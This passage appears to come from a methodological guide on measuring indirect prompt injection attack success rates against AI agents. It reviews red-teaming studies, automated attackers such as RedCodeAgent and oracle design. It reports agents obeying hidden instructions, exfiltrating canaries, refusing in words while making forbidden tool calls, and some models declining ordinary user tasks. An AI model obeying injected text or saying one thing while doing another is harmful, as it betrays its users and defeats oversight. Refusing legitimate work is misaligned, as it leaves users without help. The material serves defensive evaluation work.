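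Asking a model to pick the surface doesn't reliably help either. With one guess per case in the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.4 picked a working placement in 42% of cases, compared with 53% for the simple ranking. It seems best to test several surfaces that each agent reliably reads during the user task and to report the results for each separately.

Email bodies came last of the seven surface types in the ranking for GPT-4o, and email is the only way to reach B. If B resists more attacks than A, part of the reason may be that models give less weight to instructions in email. That is an advantage for B's owner, so it belongs in a threat comparison, but it doesn't show that B's builder did anything better.

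The same study is relevant to C, where some testers paste the hostile text into the chat. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed an instruction to copy a sensitive file 17% of the time when the instruction was in a README, and every time when it was at the end of the user's own request. Testers who paste an attack into C's chat may therefore greatly overestimate how well it would work from an order note, though labelling the pasted text as a document might reduce the difference.

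The length of the user task also matters. Guo and colleagues found a conditional ASR of 23.8% when the user asked for a single coding task, and 10.7% when the request combined four or five. If A gets long bug fixes and B gets short summaries, B may look weaker only because its tasks are shorter.

### Testing attacks on new tasks

CAISI's January 2025 exercise shows how misleading a set of old attacks can be. CAISI tested an agent powered by the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated environments for testing agents, and worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute.

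The team wrote new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack environments, even though the team hadn't written them for those environments.

That model is now two years old, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The method is still useful, particularly its use of one set of tasks to write the attacks and a held-out set to measure them.

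Without the split, chance can make a weak attack look strong. Suppose the tester writes 50 attack texts for B and tries each on the same ten user tasks, and every text has a true success rate of 10% (invented numbers). If the results are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one text will succeed on three or more of the ten tasks. The tester would then pick the best-scoring text and report an ASR of at least 30%, even though that text would succeed on only about one of ten new tasks.

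Held-out tasks also show whether an attack depends on details of the user's request. An email that mentions "today's five messages" might hijack B during the practice tasks but fail when the user asks for a search. A real attacker seldom knows what the user will ask, so success on held-out tasks is a more realistic measure.

CAISI divided the user tasks into two sets and used the same model for both. The 81% therefore applies to attackers who can practise on the model they intend to attack. CAISI doesn't report how long the red team worked or how many texts it tried, so another tester couldn't apply the same effort to a second agent. CAISI has since taken part in a much larger exercise with the company Gray Swan, in which participants compete to develop new attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes this exercise.

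### An automated attacker for coding agents

A program can apply the same effort to each agent more easily than a team of people can. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents an attacking agent that needs only black-box access to its target. It acts as a malicious user who gives a coding agent harmful requests directly, so the results don't measure indirect prompt injection, though the design would carry over to those attacks.

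RedCodeAgent starts with a harmful task, such as deleting a protected file, and a fixed prompt that asks for it. It looks up the three most similar attacks that have worked before, then either sends the prompt to the target or uses one of several tools to rewrite it. The target runs its code in a sealed container. For these tasks, a script inspects the container and reports whether the target refused, tried and failed, or succeeded, and why. RedCodeAgent uses this feedback to revise the prompt and try again, for up to 35 iterations. Its instructions forbid it from changing the goal, since it could otherwise switch to an easier one.

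The study used 810 test cases covering 27 kinds of risk. The targets were OpenCodeInterpreter (a model trained to write and run code), an agent based on the ReAct method of alternating reasoning and action, the multi-agent framework MetaGPT, and two commercial assistants, Cursor and Codeium. The attack success rates, in percent:

| Target | Fixed prompts | RedCodeAgent's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5 | 72.5 |
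| ReAct agent | 56.7 | 75.9 |
| MetaGPT | 25.0 | 45.6 |
| Cursor | 62.6 | 72.7 |
| Codeium | 61.0 | 69.9 |

The gains range from about 9 to 21 points. In the last three rows, MetaGPT, Cursor and Codeium received prompts that RedCodeAgent had already optimised in the main experiments, so the gains there show that the improved prompts also worked on other agents. They don't measure adaptation to the target, and an attacker that adapted to each of these agents might have done better.

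Part of the gain probably comes from having more tries. On OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers also tried the fixed prompts alongside four existing methods for rewriting them, and counted a success if any of the five worked. This raised the success rate to 68.6% and cut RedCodeAgent's lead to about four percentage points. RedCodeAgent was also faster, averaging 121 seconds per case, compared with 150 seconds for running the five in turn and stopping at the first success.

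The existing methods were developed to get chatbots to answer harmful questions, and some made the attack less effective. AutoDAN, for example, lowered the success rate on OpenCodeInterpreter to 29.3%. In one example, the rewritten request looked so unlike a programming task that the agent declined it as outside its field. A tester who moves an attack from one kind of agent to another should therefore check that the request is still something the new agent can do.

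RedCodeAgent's memory can also make an equal-budget test unfair. When the researchers shuffled the cases, its success rate on OpenCodeInterpreter was 70.3% with the memory and 61.2% without it. An attacker that has already practised on A would bring that experience to B, so the tester should clear the attacker's memory between agents or start it with the same memory for each.

### Replaying attacks found on GitHub

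In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for attacks that people had already posted instead of building an attacker. They searched about 143 million issues (bug reports and requests), proposed code changes and comments on GitHub for text that the website hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 19 were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for a side job, and eight to forge its verdict on an issue or code change.

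Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model received the item, a short role description (for example, an assistant that labels new issues) and four mock tools. They recorded which tool calls the model requested but executed none. They also ran every item with the hidden text removed, and counted an attack as successful only if the model took the attacker's action with the hidden text and not without it.

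Four of the models never carried out an attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. Nakibly and Babo note that small, fast models are the natural choice for agents that run on every new issue, so such models may be common in practice.

Opus and Sonnet sometimes blocked the attack by returning no answer, which also left the user's task undone. This happened on 22 of the 43 items for Opus and 16 for Sonnet. After the researchers removed the hidden text, Opus still gave no answer to six items and Sonnet to four.

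The study has several limits:

- Each model gave one response per item, so the researchers could judge an attack with several steps only on its first.
- The tools were mocks, and the role descriptions only approximated the instructions of the agents that the attackers had targeted.
- The search covered hidden text only, so it missed attacks in plain sight.
- Eleven of the 43 attacks were the same bait issue, which one account had posted in 11 repositories, so the set contains less variety than its size suggests.

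The imperfect copies matter because many attackers tailored their text to a particular agent. More than half of the 43 attacks addressed a specific agent run by the project, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields. Such an attack may work on its intended target but fail on a model with different tools.

RedCodeAgent's much higher success rates don't contradict this result, because the test conditions differed. Its attacker was the user, could revise a failed prompt, and faced older targets. The GitHub texts came from outsiders and were each tried only once against newer models. The replay estimates how well copies of past attacks work on new targets, which helps in judging the everyday threat. It doesn't show what the same people could do after seeing their first attempt fail, and at least one of them filed the same request again in disguise.

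### Fixed or adaptive attacks

The GitHub replay used fixed attacks, whose text doesn't depend on how the target behaves. RedCodeAgent and CAISI's red team used adaptive attacks, which they revised based on how the target responded.

Fixed attacks are repeatable, so another tester can run the same text on the same agent to check the result, or on a later version to see what has changed. They are also cheap, which matters most for a hosted agent like C.

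The main weakness of giving every agent the same attack is that the results may not show how the agents differ. When Guo and colleagues gave eight agents identical text in the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o had a conditional ASR of 43.6% and Gemini-3.1-Pro 19.3%, while the other six scored between 0% and 0.3%. Those six could still differ widely in how well they resist a better attack. In a separate test on GPT-5.4, three fixed templates never succeeded, but text from an attacker model trained only against GPT-4o succeeded in 33.3% of 30 cases. The templates failed even at the surfaces the trained attacker had chosen, so placement alone can't explain the difference.

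Fixed attack text can also favour some agents by accident. The template that Guo and colleagues print addresses the model as GPT-4. If Claude and Gemini received the same wording, the wrong name was an extra clue that the message wasn't meant for them.

Adaptive attacks are closer to what a determined attacker does, but the result depends heavily on the attacker's resources. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget. The paper also reports that earlier adaptive attacks were hard to compare with its own because few had reproducible implementations. A claim that an agent "resists adaptive attacks" therefore means little without a description of the attacker and its budget, and preferably the code.

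A failed adaptive attack is also hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tried an automated attacker on its model. The attacker got no signal about which attempts were better, so it couldn't improve, and the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. Giving the attacker the same feedback on every agent can cause the same problem. If the tester tells the attacker only whether the canary arrived, A and B get the same treatment, but an attacker that never succeeds learns nothing about how close it came. Search methods described in *PIPETTE* (2026) avoid this by having a judge model score how near each run came to the attacker's goal. This scoring requires a trace, which C can't supply.

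Adaptive tests can also exaggerate the real threat. An attacker can install A, a commercial product, and practise on it in private. B is one company's own code, so an outsider would have to practise on the live system, perhaps without ever seeing whether an email worked. Hundreds of tries with instant feedback are therefore realistic for A but probably not for B.

A protocol can report results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) does this for a defence trained into small models. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 2.9% across five families of held-out fixed attacks and 7.5% for the hardest of six adaptive attacks. Successful adaptive attacks took a median of 19 iterations, compared with 11 against an earlier defence. The number of iterations can distinguish between two agents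 even when attacks eventually succeed against both.

The tester could first run a fixed set of attacks with the same goals against A and B. One adaptive attacker could then refine these texts on practice tasks, with the same budget and feedback for each agent. The tester would save the best texts and run them several times on held-out tasks. Another tester could repeat this last step exactly, even if a new search would produce different texts. The tester could also add the saved texts to the fixed set for the next version of each agent, although a text refined on A's repository files would probably be of little use against B's inbox.

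## Deciding from outside whether an attack succeeded

Checking whether B's canary reached the forbidden address identifies the successful attacks, but it doesn't show why the others failed. B may have ignored the hostile email, never opened it or crashed, so two agents can have the same ASR for different reasons.

### The stages of an attack

For an indirect prompt injection to succeed, the agent has to read the injected text, it has to attempt the attacker's action, and the action has to take effect. An attempt here means that the model requests the action, for example by requesting an email that contains the canary. The action takes effect when the email goes out. An attack can't reach one stage without passing the stage before, so the ASR is a product of three probabilities:

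ASR = P(read) × P(attempt given read) × P(effect given attempt)

Suppose a tester runs agents A and B 100 times each (all numbers are invented). A opens the file containing the attack in 50 runs and attempts the attacker's action in 20 of those, or 40%. B reads the email containing the attack in all 100 runs and attempts the action in 20, or 20%. If every attempt succeeds, both agents have an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%.

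The agents still need different fixes. A complies twice as often as B once it has read the attack, but it often doesn't open the file, which lowers its ASR. An attacker who found a file that A always opens might raise A's ASR to about 40%, while B's can't rise in this way. The 40% is a rough guess, because the runs in which A opened the file may have involved longer tasks or differed in other ways that affected compliance.

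Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, found a real case of this. The study gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks, each designed around a sequence of three tools, and placed the attack in the result of a different tool each time. Moving it from the first tool to the second cut the ASR from 60% to 20%:

| Attack placed in | Never exposed | Resisted | Succeeded | ASR | Success given exposure |
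|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool's result | 2 | 6 | 12 | 60% | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Second tool's result | 13 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 4 of 7 (57%) |

Most of the drop occurred because fewer runs were exposed to the attack. The agent often had its answer after one tool call and stopped before reaching it. The seven exposed runs in the second row are also an unusual group, since three of the four successes came from file tasks, where the agent needed the second tool to read the document.

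Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% in the same study. When the attack was in the first tool's result, the model called no tools in nine of the 20 runs and so never saw the attack. Only the other 11 runs test its resistance. In all four data-deletion tasks, it called no tools and either declined the user's own request or recommended doing the work by hand.

Rashidi inferred exposure by counting tool calls, which can misclassify runs. In one successful attack, the agent called the third tool first. If the agent had read the attack there and ignored it, the run would have been counted as "never exposed".

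### Checking whether the agent read the attack

A tester who has a trace can search the tool results sent to the model for the attack text. Otherwise, the tester has to rely on indirect signs. If the attack on A is on a web page that the tester hosts, the server log shows whether A fetched the page. A mail server can also record that B fetched the hostile email, but B's harness may have shortened the message before the model received it.

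For all three agents, the tester can make the user task depend on a harmless fact placed after the attack in the same text. For example, C's order note could end with a delivery code, and the customer could ask C for it. If C gives the right code, it retrieved the note, and the attack probably reached the model too, unless a filter removed only that part. If C doesn't give the code, the result is ambiguous, because C may have read the whole note and treated it as suspicious.

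### Whether the user finds out

Whether the agent tells the user what it did after a successful attack affects the harm but not the attack success rate (ASR). If the agent reports that it forwarded a message to an unknown address, the user can at least warn someone, but an attack followed by an ordinary summary may go unnoticed for months.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a whole computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In a set of 50 high-risk tasks, two of the agents also finished the user's task every time an attack succeeded, so their users would have had little reason to check further.

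Some tests, such as those in *SIR* (2026), which also covers computer-use agents, count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's command while still pursuing the user's goal. Under that rule, a run in which B sends the canary and then abandons the summary would count as a failed attack, but the mail-server check would count it as a success. ASRs based on these two rules are not comparable.

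### Starting an attack and completing it

An agent can also accept the attacker's instruction and then fail to carry it out. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 84 tasks on copies of GitLab and Reddit, measured this separately for web agents. The attacker could only post content as an ordinary user and had goals such as deleting a project or adding an outsider to it.

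GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions in each run and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's goal. A fixed rule then checked whether the website's final state matched the attacker's goal. Attacks diverted agents in roughly 16% to 86% of tasks, depending on the agent, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. An agent based on OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both measures, at 85.7% and 16.7%.

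Evtimov and colleagues also labelled one GPT-4o agent's actions by hand. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the attack served the attacker. It sometimes returned to the user's task later, and often got confused and clicked on unrelated things. They call this "security by incompetence".

Attacks can also rank differently on the two measures. Against o1, one of the study's two attack formats diverted the agent in 97.6% of tasks and reached its goal in 9.5%. The other diverted the agent less often (73.8%) but reached its goal more often (23.8%). A tester who recorded only diversions would have judged the less damaging format to be the worse one.

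These 2025 results are out of date, and later evidence suggests that incompetence protected agents only temporarily. On the 50 high-risk tasks in *RedTeamCUA*, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the attack in 15 runs and failed to complete it in seven. The later Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reach it in two of 46 runs and failed to complete it in one, and attacks on it succeeded 83% of the time. The 83% can't be compared directly with *WASP*'s 17%, because the tasks differ and Liao and colleagues chose the 50 that had worked best against earlier agents. But the two Claude models were tested on the same tasks, and capability failures nearly disappeared in the later one.

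### Types of oracle and their errors

An oracle can count a success that didn't happen or miss one that did. The common types make different errors:

| Oracle | Can count a false success if | Can miss a success if | Works without a trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching strings in tool-call arguments | The agent uses the string for a harmless purpose | The agent encodes the string or uses a tool that isn't on the list | No |
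| Comparing the environment before and after | The user task makes the same change | The action leaves no lasting change or happens after the check | Yes, if the tester can inspect the environment |
| Canary and monitored endpoint | Other software delivers the canary | The agent alters the canary or sends it elsewhere | Yes |
| Model as judge | The judge mistakes discussing an action for taking it | The attack text misleads the judge | Only for what the replies show |
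| Agent's own report | The agent claims an action that it didn't complete | The agent leaves the action out or denies it | Yes, but unreliable |

**String matching.** Rashidi counted an attack as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address or file path, appeared in the arguments of certain tool calls. This check is easy to run and repeatable, but the tools included web search, so an attack would have counted as successful even if the agent had only searched for the attacker's address to check whether it was legitimate. The method also detects the calls an agent requests, whether or not they run, so if the harness blocks a call, the tester needs further evidence to tell whether the attack had any effect.

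Testers can estimate false alarms by running harmless tasks. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) used fixed rules to detect forbidden tool calls and ran 3,887 legitimate interactions as a control. The rules flagged 147 of them (3.8%), and 92 of those came from DeepSeek V3.2. In one case, the user asked DeepSeek to check a single setting. The agent found it, then made another call that retrieved the entire configuration, which the user hadn't asked for. The rule flagged this as exposing secrets, although nobody had attacked the agent.

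**Comparing states.** The tester records the environment before and after the run and compares the two, for example to see whether A changed a file outside the user's task. This works however the agent made the change. A control run without the attack shows which changes the user's task causes by itself. The main weakness is that some harmful actions don't change the recorded state. For example, comparing the repository's files won't reveal that A read a password file and sent its contents to a website.

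**Canaries and monitored endpoints.** A long random string won't turn up at the forbidden address by chance, so canaries produce few false successes. Other software causes most of them. For example, if the canary is part of a web address, a mail scanner that opens links can deliver it without any action by B. The tester can check for this by sending the same email while B is switched off.

Each run needs its own canary, because C may send an email after the next run has started. If the canary comes from the attacker's email, its arrival shows that B sent something it shouldn't have. If the tester instead hides it in a confidential message, its arrival also shows that B read that message and disclosed its contents.

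The tester can use a planted canary to detect some of C's otherwise hidden lookups. If allowed to open two test accounts, the tester puts a canary in an order on the second and attacks C through the first. If the canary appears in the first account's chat, C has disclosed another customer's data. Yang and colleagues also use canaries to verify findings in AI-Infra-Guard.

**Models as judges.** It is hard to write fixed rules that detect whether an agent has begun to pursue the attacker's goal, so *WASP* and *RedTeamCUA* use GPT-4o to judge this. Liao and colleagues use scripts to decide whether the attack succeeded, partly because a judge that reads the injected text can also be manipulated by it. Judges also make ordinary mistakes. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an earlier benchmark, ToolEmu, whose model judge agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.478, where 0 is chance agreement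 and 1 is perfect. If testers know a judge's error rate, they can partly correct for it.

Model judges do better on simpler questions, such as whether a response is a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira found that a model judge and a fixed list of refusal phrases agreed 97.1% of the time. In 135 of the 140 disagreements, the phrase list had missed a refusal.

The tester could ask the agent whether it emailed a stranger. This takes almost no effort, but the answer comes from the same model that the attack may have hijacked. The answer is useful for deciding whether the agent told the user about the email, but it is weak evidence for everything else.

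When no trace is available, the best choice is usually a canary with a monitored endpoint, supported by a state comparison wherever the tester controls the environment. Both methods work well for A. For B they cover the mailbox, and for C they cover only the replies and the test accounts.

### Judging coding agents by their effects

*Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of oracle can change the result. It tested the open frameworks ReAct, CodeAct and OpenCodeInterpreter with several models, and also Codex with GPT-5.1 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The harmful requests came from the user, so the study doesn't measure indirect prompt injection, but its way of deciding whether an attack succeeded would work for that too.

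The test cases cover eight domains and 25 scenarios, with 30 unsafe operations per scenario. Each operation has its own test, which checks tool calls, program output and file changes for evidence that the operation happened. The oracle labels a run a success if the evidence passes that test, a rejection if the agent refuses, and a failure if the agent accepts the task but the evidence is missing. Every run starts in a fresh container.

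An attacker model, GPT-4.1, rewrites each request as ordinary engineering work and revises it after a rejection or failure. It never decides whether an attack succeeded. If it did, mistaking a failed attack for a success would end the search and add a false success to the results.

Each agent first received the unsafe request in plain words, either as code to run or as a text description. The results, in rounded percentages, with averages over 12 combinations of framework and model in the first two rows:

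| Agent and type of request | Plain: refused | Plain: failed | Plain: succeeded | Reworded: refused | Reworded: failed | Reworded: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open frameworks, code | 34 | 22 | 44 | 4 | 23 | 74 |
| Open frameworks, text | 52 | 20 | 28 | 10 | 37 | 53 |
| Codex, code | 17 | 3 | 80 | 2 | 1 | 97 |
| Codex, text | 14 | 6 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Code, code | 28 | 2 | 70 | 8 | 0 | 92 |
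| Claude Code, text | 34 | 5 | 61 | 7 | 6 | 87 |

The paper's main claim is that agents refuse 44% of plain code requests and 28% of plain text requests, yet carry out 74% and 54% after rewording. It calls this difference a gap between language and execution. But its own table lists 44% and 28% as the success rates for plain requests in the open frameworks. The refusal rates are 34% for code and 52% for text, and the success rate for reworded text requests averages 53%, not 54%.

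Even after correction, the figures show that an agent's refusal of a plain request is a poor predictor of what it will do when the wording changes. The refusals and the successes come from different requests, so the figures don't show that agents say one thing and do another.

The "failed" columns are the best reason to check effects. With CodeAct and GPT-4o, rewording cut refusals of text requests from 82% to 5%. Counting every accepted request as a successful attack would give an ASR of 95%, but the oracle found evidence of the unsafe operation in only 40% of cases. In another 55%, the agent accepted the task but didn't complete the operation.

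Ge and colleagues found a similar difference when they removed the revision step. For code requests to a ReAct agent using GPT-4o, rewording alone cut refusals from 38% to 8% but raised the attack success rate by less than one percentage point.

The oracle detects only the effects its tests describe, so it can miss partial or unexpected harm. It also depends on a sandbox that records tool calls and file changes, and a tester could build that sandbox for A but not for C.

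### Refusing in words while acting

To find out whether an agent's words match its actions, the tester has to score both in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira did this for six models, using simulated tools in regulated fields such as finance and medicine. The user asked directly for restricted data, so the test didn't cover indirect injection. Fixed rules checked the tool calls, and a list of phrases was used to detect refusals in the final message. A message that refused but revealed planted personal data didn't count as a safe refusal.

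The mismatch varied widely between models. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave a safe refusal in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7.2% of its safe-refusal runs. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its message but put the real values in its tool calls.

Not every mismatch is deceptive, because an agent might retrieve a record, realise it shouldn't share it, and refuse honestly in its closing message. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't always establish the order of events or the agent's intent. But a tester who read only the messages would have scored all 211 runs as safe.

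*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares models' refusals in chat with their behaviour when they have tools. Across 2,304 prompts, a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, models made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. Testing C's model only in chat could therefore make C look much safer than it is.

### Separating the outcomes

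The stages give a more useful set of outcomes than success and failure:

| Outcome | Example with B | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | B summarises only the newest messages and skips the hostile one | Trace, or other evidence that the text didn't reach the model |
| Resisted | B reads the hostile email and only writes the summary | Proof of exposure, and a trace without an attempt |
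| Attempted but blocked | The model requests the email, and the list of allowed recipients stops it | Trace or harness log |
| Attempted but incapable | The model gets the address wrong or runs out of steps | Trace, or mail to a misspelled address on the tester's domain |
| Crashed | B stops with an error and the canary never arrives | Error message or missing reply |
| Succeeded | The canary reaches the forbidden address | Mail server |

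If B sends the canary and then crashes, the run belongs under "succeeded", with the crash recorded separately.

Liao and colleagues inspected the runs on their 50 high-risk tasks by hand and sorted them into similar categories, which the following table matches to the ones above. Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, prompts a person to confirm critical actions and to respond when it detects a possible injection. The second row shows how it performs if that person always lets it continue.

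| Agent | Never exposed | Resisted | Blocked | Incapable | Crashed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | 6 | 33 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Operator, always allowed to continue | 11 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 38 |
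| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The fit isn't perfect, because Operator's check for injections may stop a run before the agent attempts anything, and "crashed" covers runs that ended suddenly for any reason. The row for Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds up to 47 rather than 50, and the row for Opus 4.5 covers 46 runs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the attack in 35 of 50 runs, attempted the attacker's action in 32 of those, and completed it in 25. The formula gives 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.78, or about 0.50. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the attack in all 50 runs, recognised it in 25, and completed the attacker's action in the other 25. A tester who counted every unsuccessful attack as evidence of safety would rate the two agents equally safe, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted only three attacks and Claude Opus 4.6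 resisted 25.

Each kind of unsuccessful attack means something different for the agent's owner:

- Low exposure may disappear when the attacker moves the text or the user changes the task. Liao and colleagues also ran these tasks with the agent starting on the page that contained the attack. The ASR for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was then 100%, although this partly reflects how they chose the tasks.
- Incapacity may disappear with the next model, as it did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. A company that upgrades the model behind B to get better summaries could also make B better at carrying out attacks.
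- A block is a real defence, but it depends on the configuration. Operator's ASR rose from 10% to 42% when nobody used its checks to stop it. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions, with no detectable change in how often the models attempted those calls.
- A crash stops the attacker and usually the user as well. The attack may also succeed when the user tries again.

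An agent that hardly uses its tools can look safe for the same reason as one that never reaches the attack. In the study by Cartagena and Teixeira, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Avoiding tools can be a sensible response to a harmful request from the user, but in an indirect injection test it leaves a legitimate task undone.

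For C, the tester often can't separate these outcomes. If C gives the customer the delivery code and the canary never arrives, C was probably exposed, but it may have resisted the attack, been blocked, or tried and failed. The tester can record this as "exposed, no success seen". To compare C fairly with A and B, the tester can score all three agents with the broad categories that can be observed for C, and report the finer breakdown for A and B separately.

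## What an attack success rate measures

Suppose B sends the canary in 10 of 100 runs (invented numbers). Its ASR for those runs is exactly 10%. But B's builder wants to know how B will cope with attacks that weren't in the test, and a buyer may want to know whether B is safer than A. Both are using the 10% to estimate something beyond those 100 runs, and they can't use it properly until someone specifies what that is.

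### The quantity behind the number

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of ASRs fail at this point. It uses a distinction from statistics between an estimate, the number a study produces, and an estimand, the quantity the study is meant to measure. In a medical trial, the estimate could be the share of trial patients who survive three years. The estimand would then be the share who would survive three years among everyone who might get the treatment, and doctors are referring to this second share when they call one treatment better than another.

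The estimand behind an ASR is a probability of attack success, and Chouldechova and colleagues define it with a "probabilistic threat model" that has three parts:

- The success criteria define exactly which behaviour counts as a successful attack. They are an ideal rule, which the oracle in a real test only approximates.
- The goal distribution specifies which attacker goals matter and how common each one is. The goals in a test are a sample from it.
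- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints, such as whether the attacker can practise on the system.

The tester also has to choose how to combine several tries at one goal into a single result.

For B, the success criterion could be that B emails the canary to an address the user never authorised. The goals could be those of a stranger who wants something from an office mailbox, and the conditions could let the stranger send one email and get no feedback. If the stranger can send ten emails, the ASR estimates a different quantity, even though B hasn't changed.

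Two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities they are meant to estimate are worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each ASR measures the quantity it is meant to. A trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had. A confidence interval can't correct this mismatch, because it accounts only for chance variation in the sample.

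Using the same procedure on both systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained its newest model on the benchmark, the test doesn't measure the same thing for that model as for the other system. Identical procedures aren't always necessary either. Chouldechova and colleagues note that measuring toxic speech in Canada requires one definition but different procedures for English and French. Similarly, a tester can attack A through a repository file and B through an email and still compare them, provided the success criteria, goals and conditions match.

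Matching the goals is the hard part. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that benchmark builders have no principled way to make goals equally difficult across categories of harm, so a comparison may set easy goals in one category against hard goals in another. One solution is to sample goals from real use, so that each ASR at least reflects what the system faces. The 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub are a small start for agents like A, but a company's own email assistant probably has no such public record.

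### One try compared with hundreds

The examples in *Comparison requires valid measurement* come from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a chatbot answer harmful requests, but the problems also arise with agents. In one example, Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, had an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for the established method, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request.

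However, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses per request for their own method and used the one that a scoring model rated highest, while they generated only one response for the established method. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. The difference between 89% and 31% could therefore come largely from the number of tries.

To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 responses per request under each of 49 settings. With one response per request, the ASR stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose as the settings became more random.

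More randomness lowered the success probability for many requests but raised it slightly for others where it had been almost zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for a single try, but not over 49 tries, because a request with a 2% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues also ran an experiment with 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods. In that comparison, Llama 2 7B Chat had an ASR of 31% when each plain request was sent once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a very random setting and got 83%. This was about as good as the best of the 17 methods, which had reached 88% with about 50 tries, while most of the others were below 60% on this model. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't exactly comparable.

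A tester who tries an elaborate attack 50 times against B should therefore also try a plain injected instruction 50 times. Otherwise, the result doesn't show whether the elaborate wording helped.

The choice of goals can also make an ASR invalid. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded especially often on requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. An agent test has the same problem if the attacker's goal is something the user would have been happy for the agent to do.

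### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest public data set on these questions for agents comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026). The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool, and 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The published results cover 37 of these, because the other four belonged to a pilot round.

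Each scenario begins with a recorded conversation in which an agent is partway through a user task. The participant writes a missing part of one tool result, such as the body of an email. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the participant tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The participant sees the whole conversation and knows which harmful action the agent has to take. The model then continues for one turn, which can include several tool calls.

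Of the 41 scenarios, 32 use both a tool judge and a response judge, seven use only the tool judge and two use only the response judge. The tool judge is a program that checks whether the agent took the harmful action. The response judge is a model that scores the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the response conceals the attack. The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this data.

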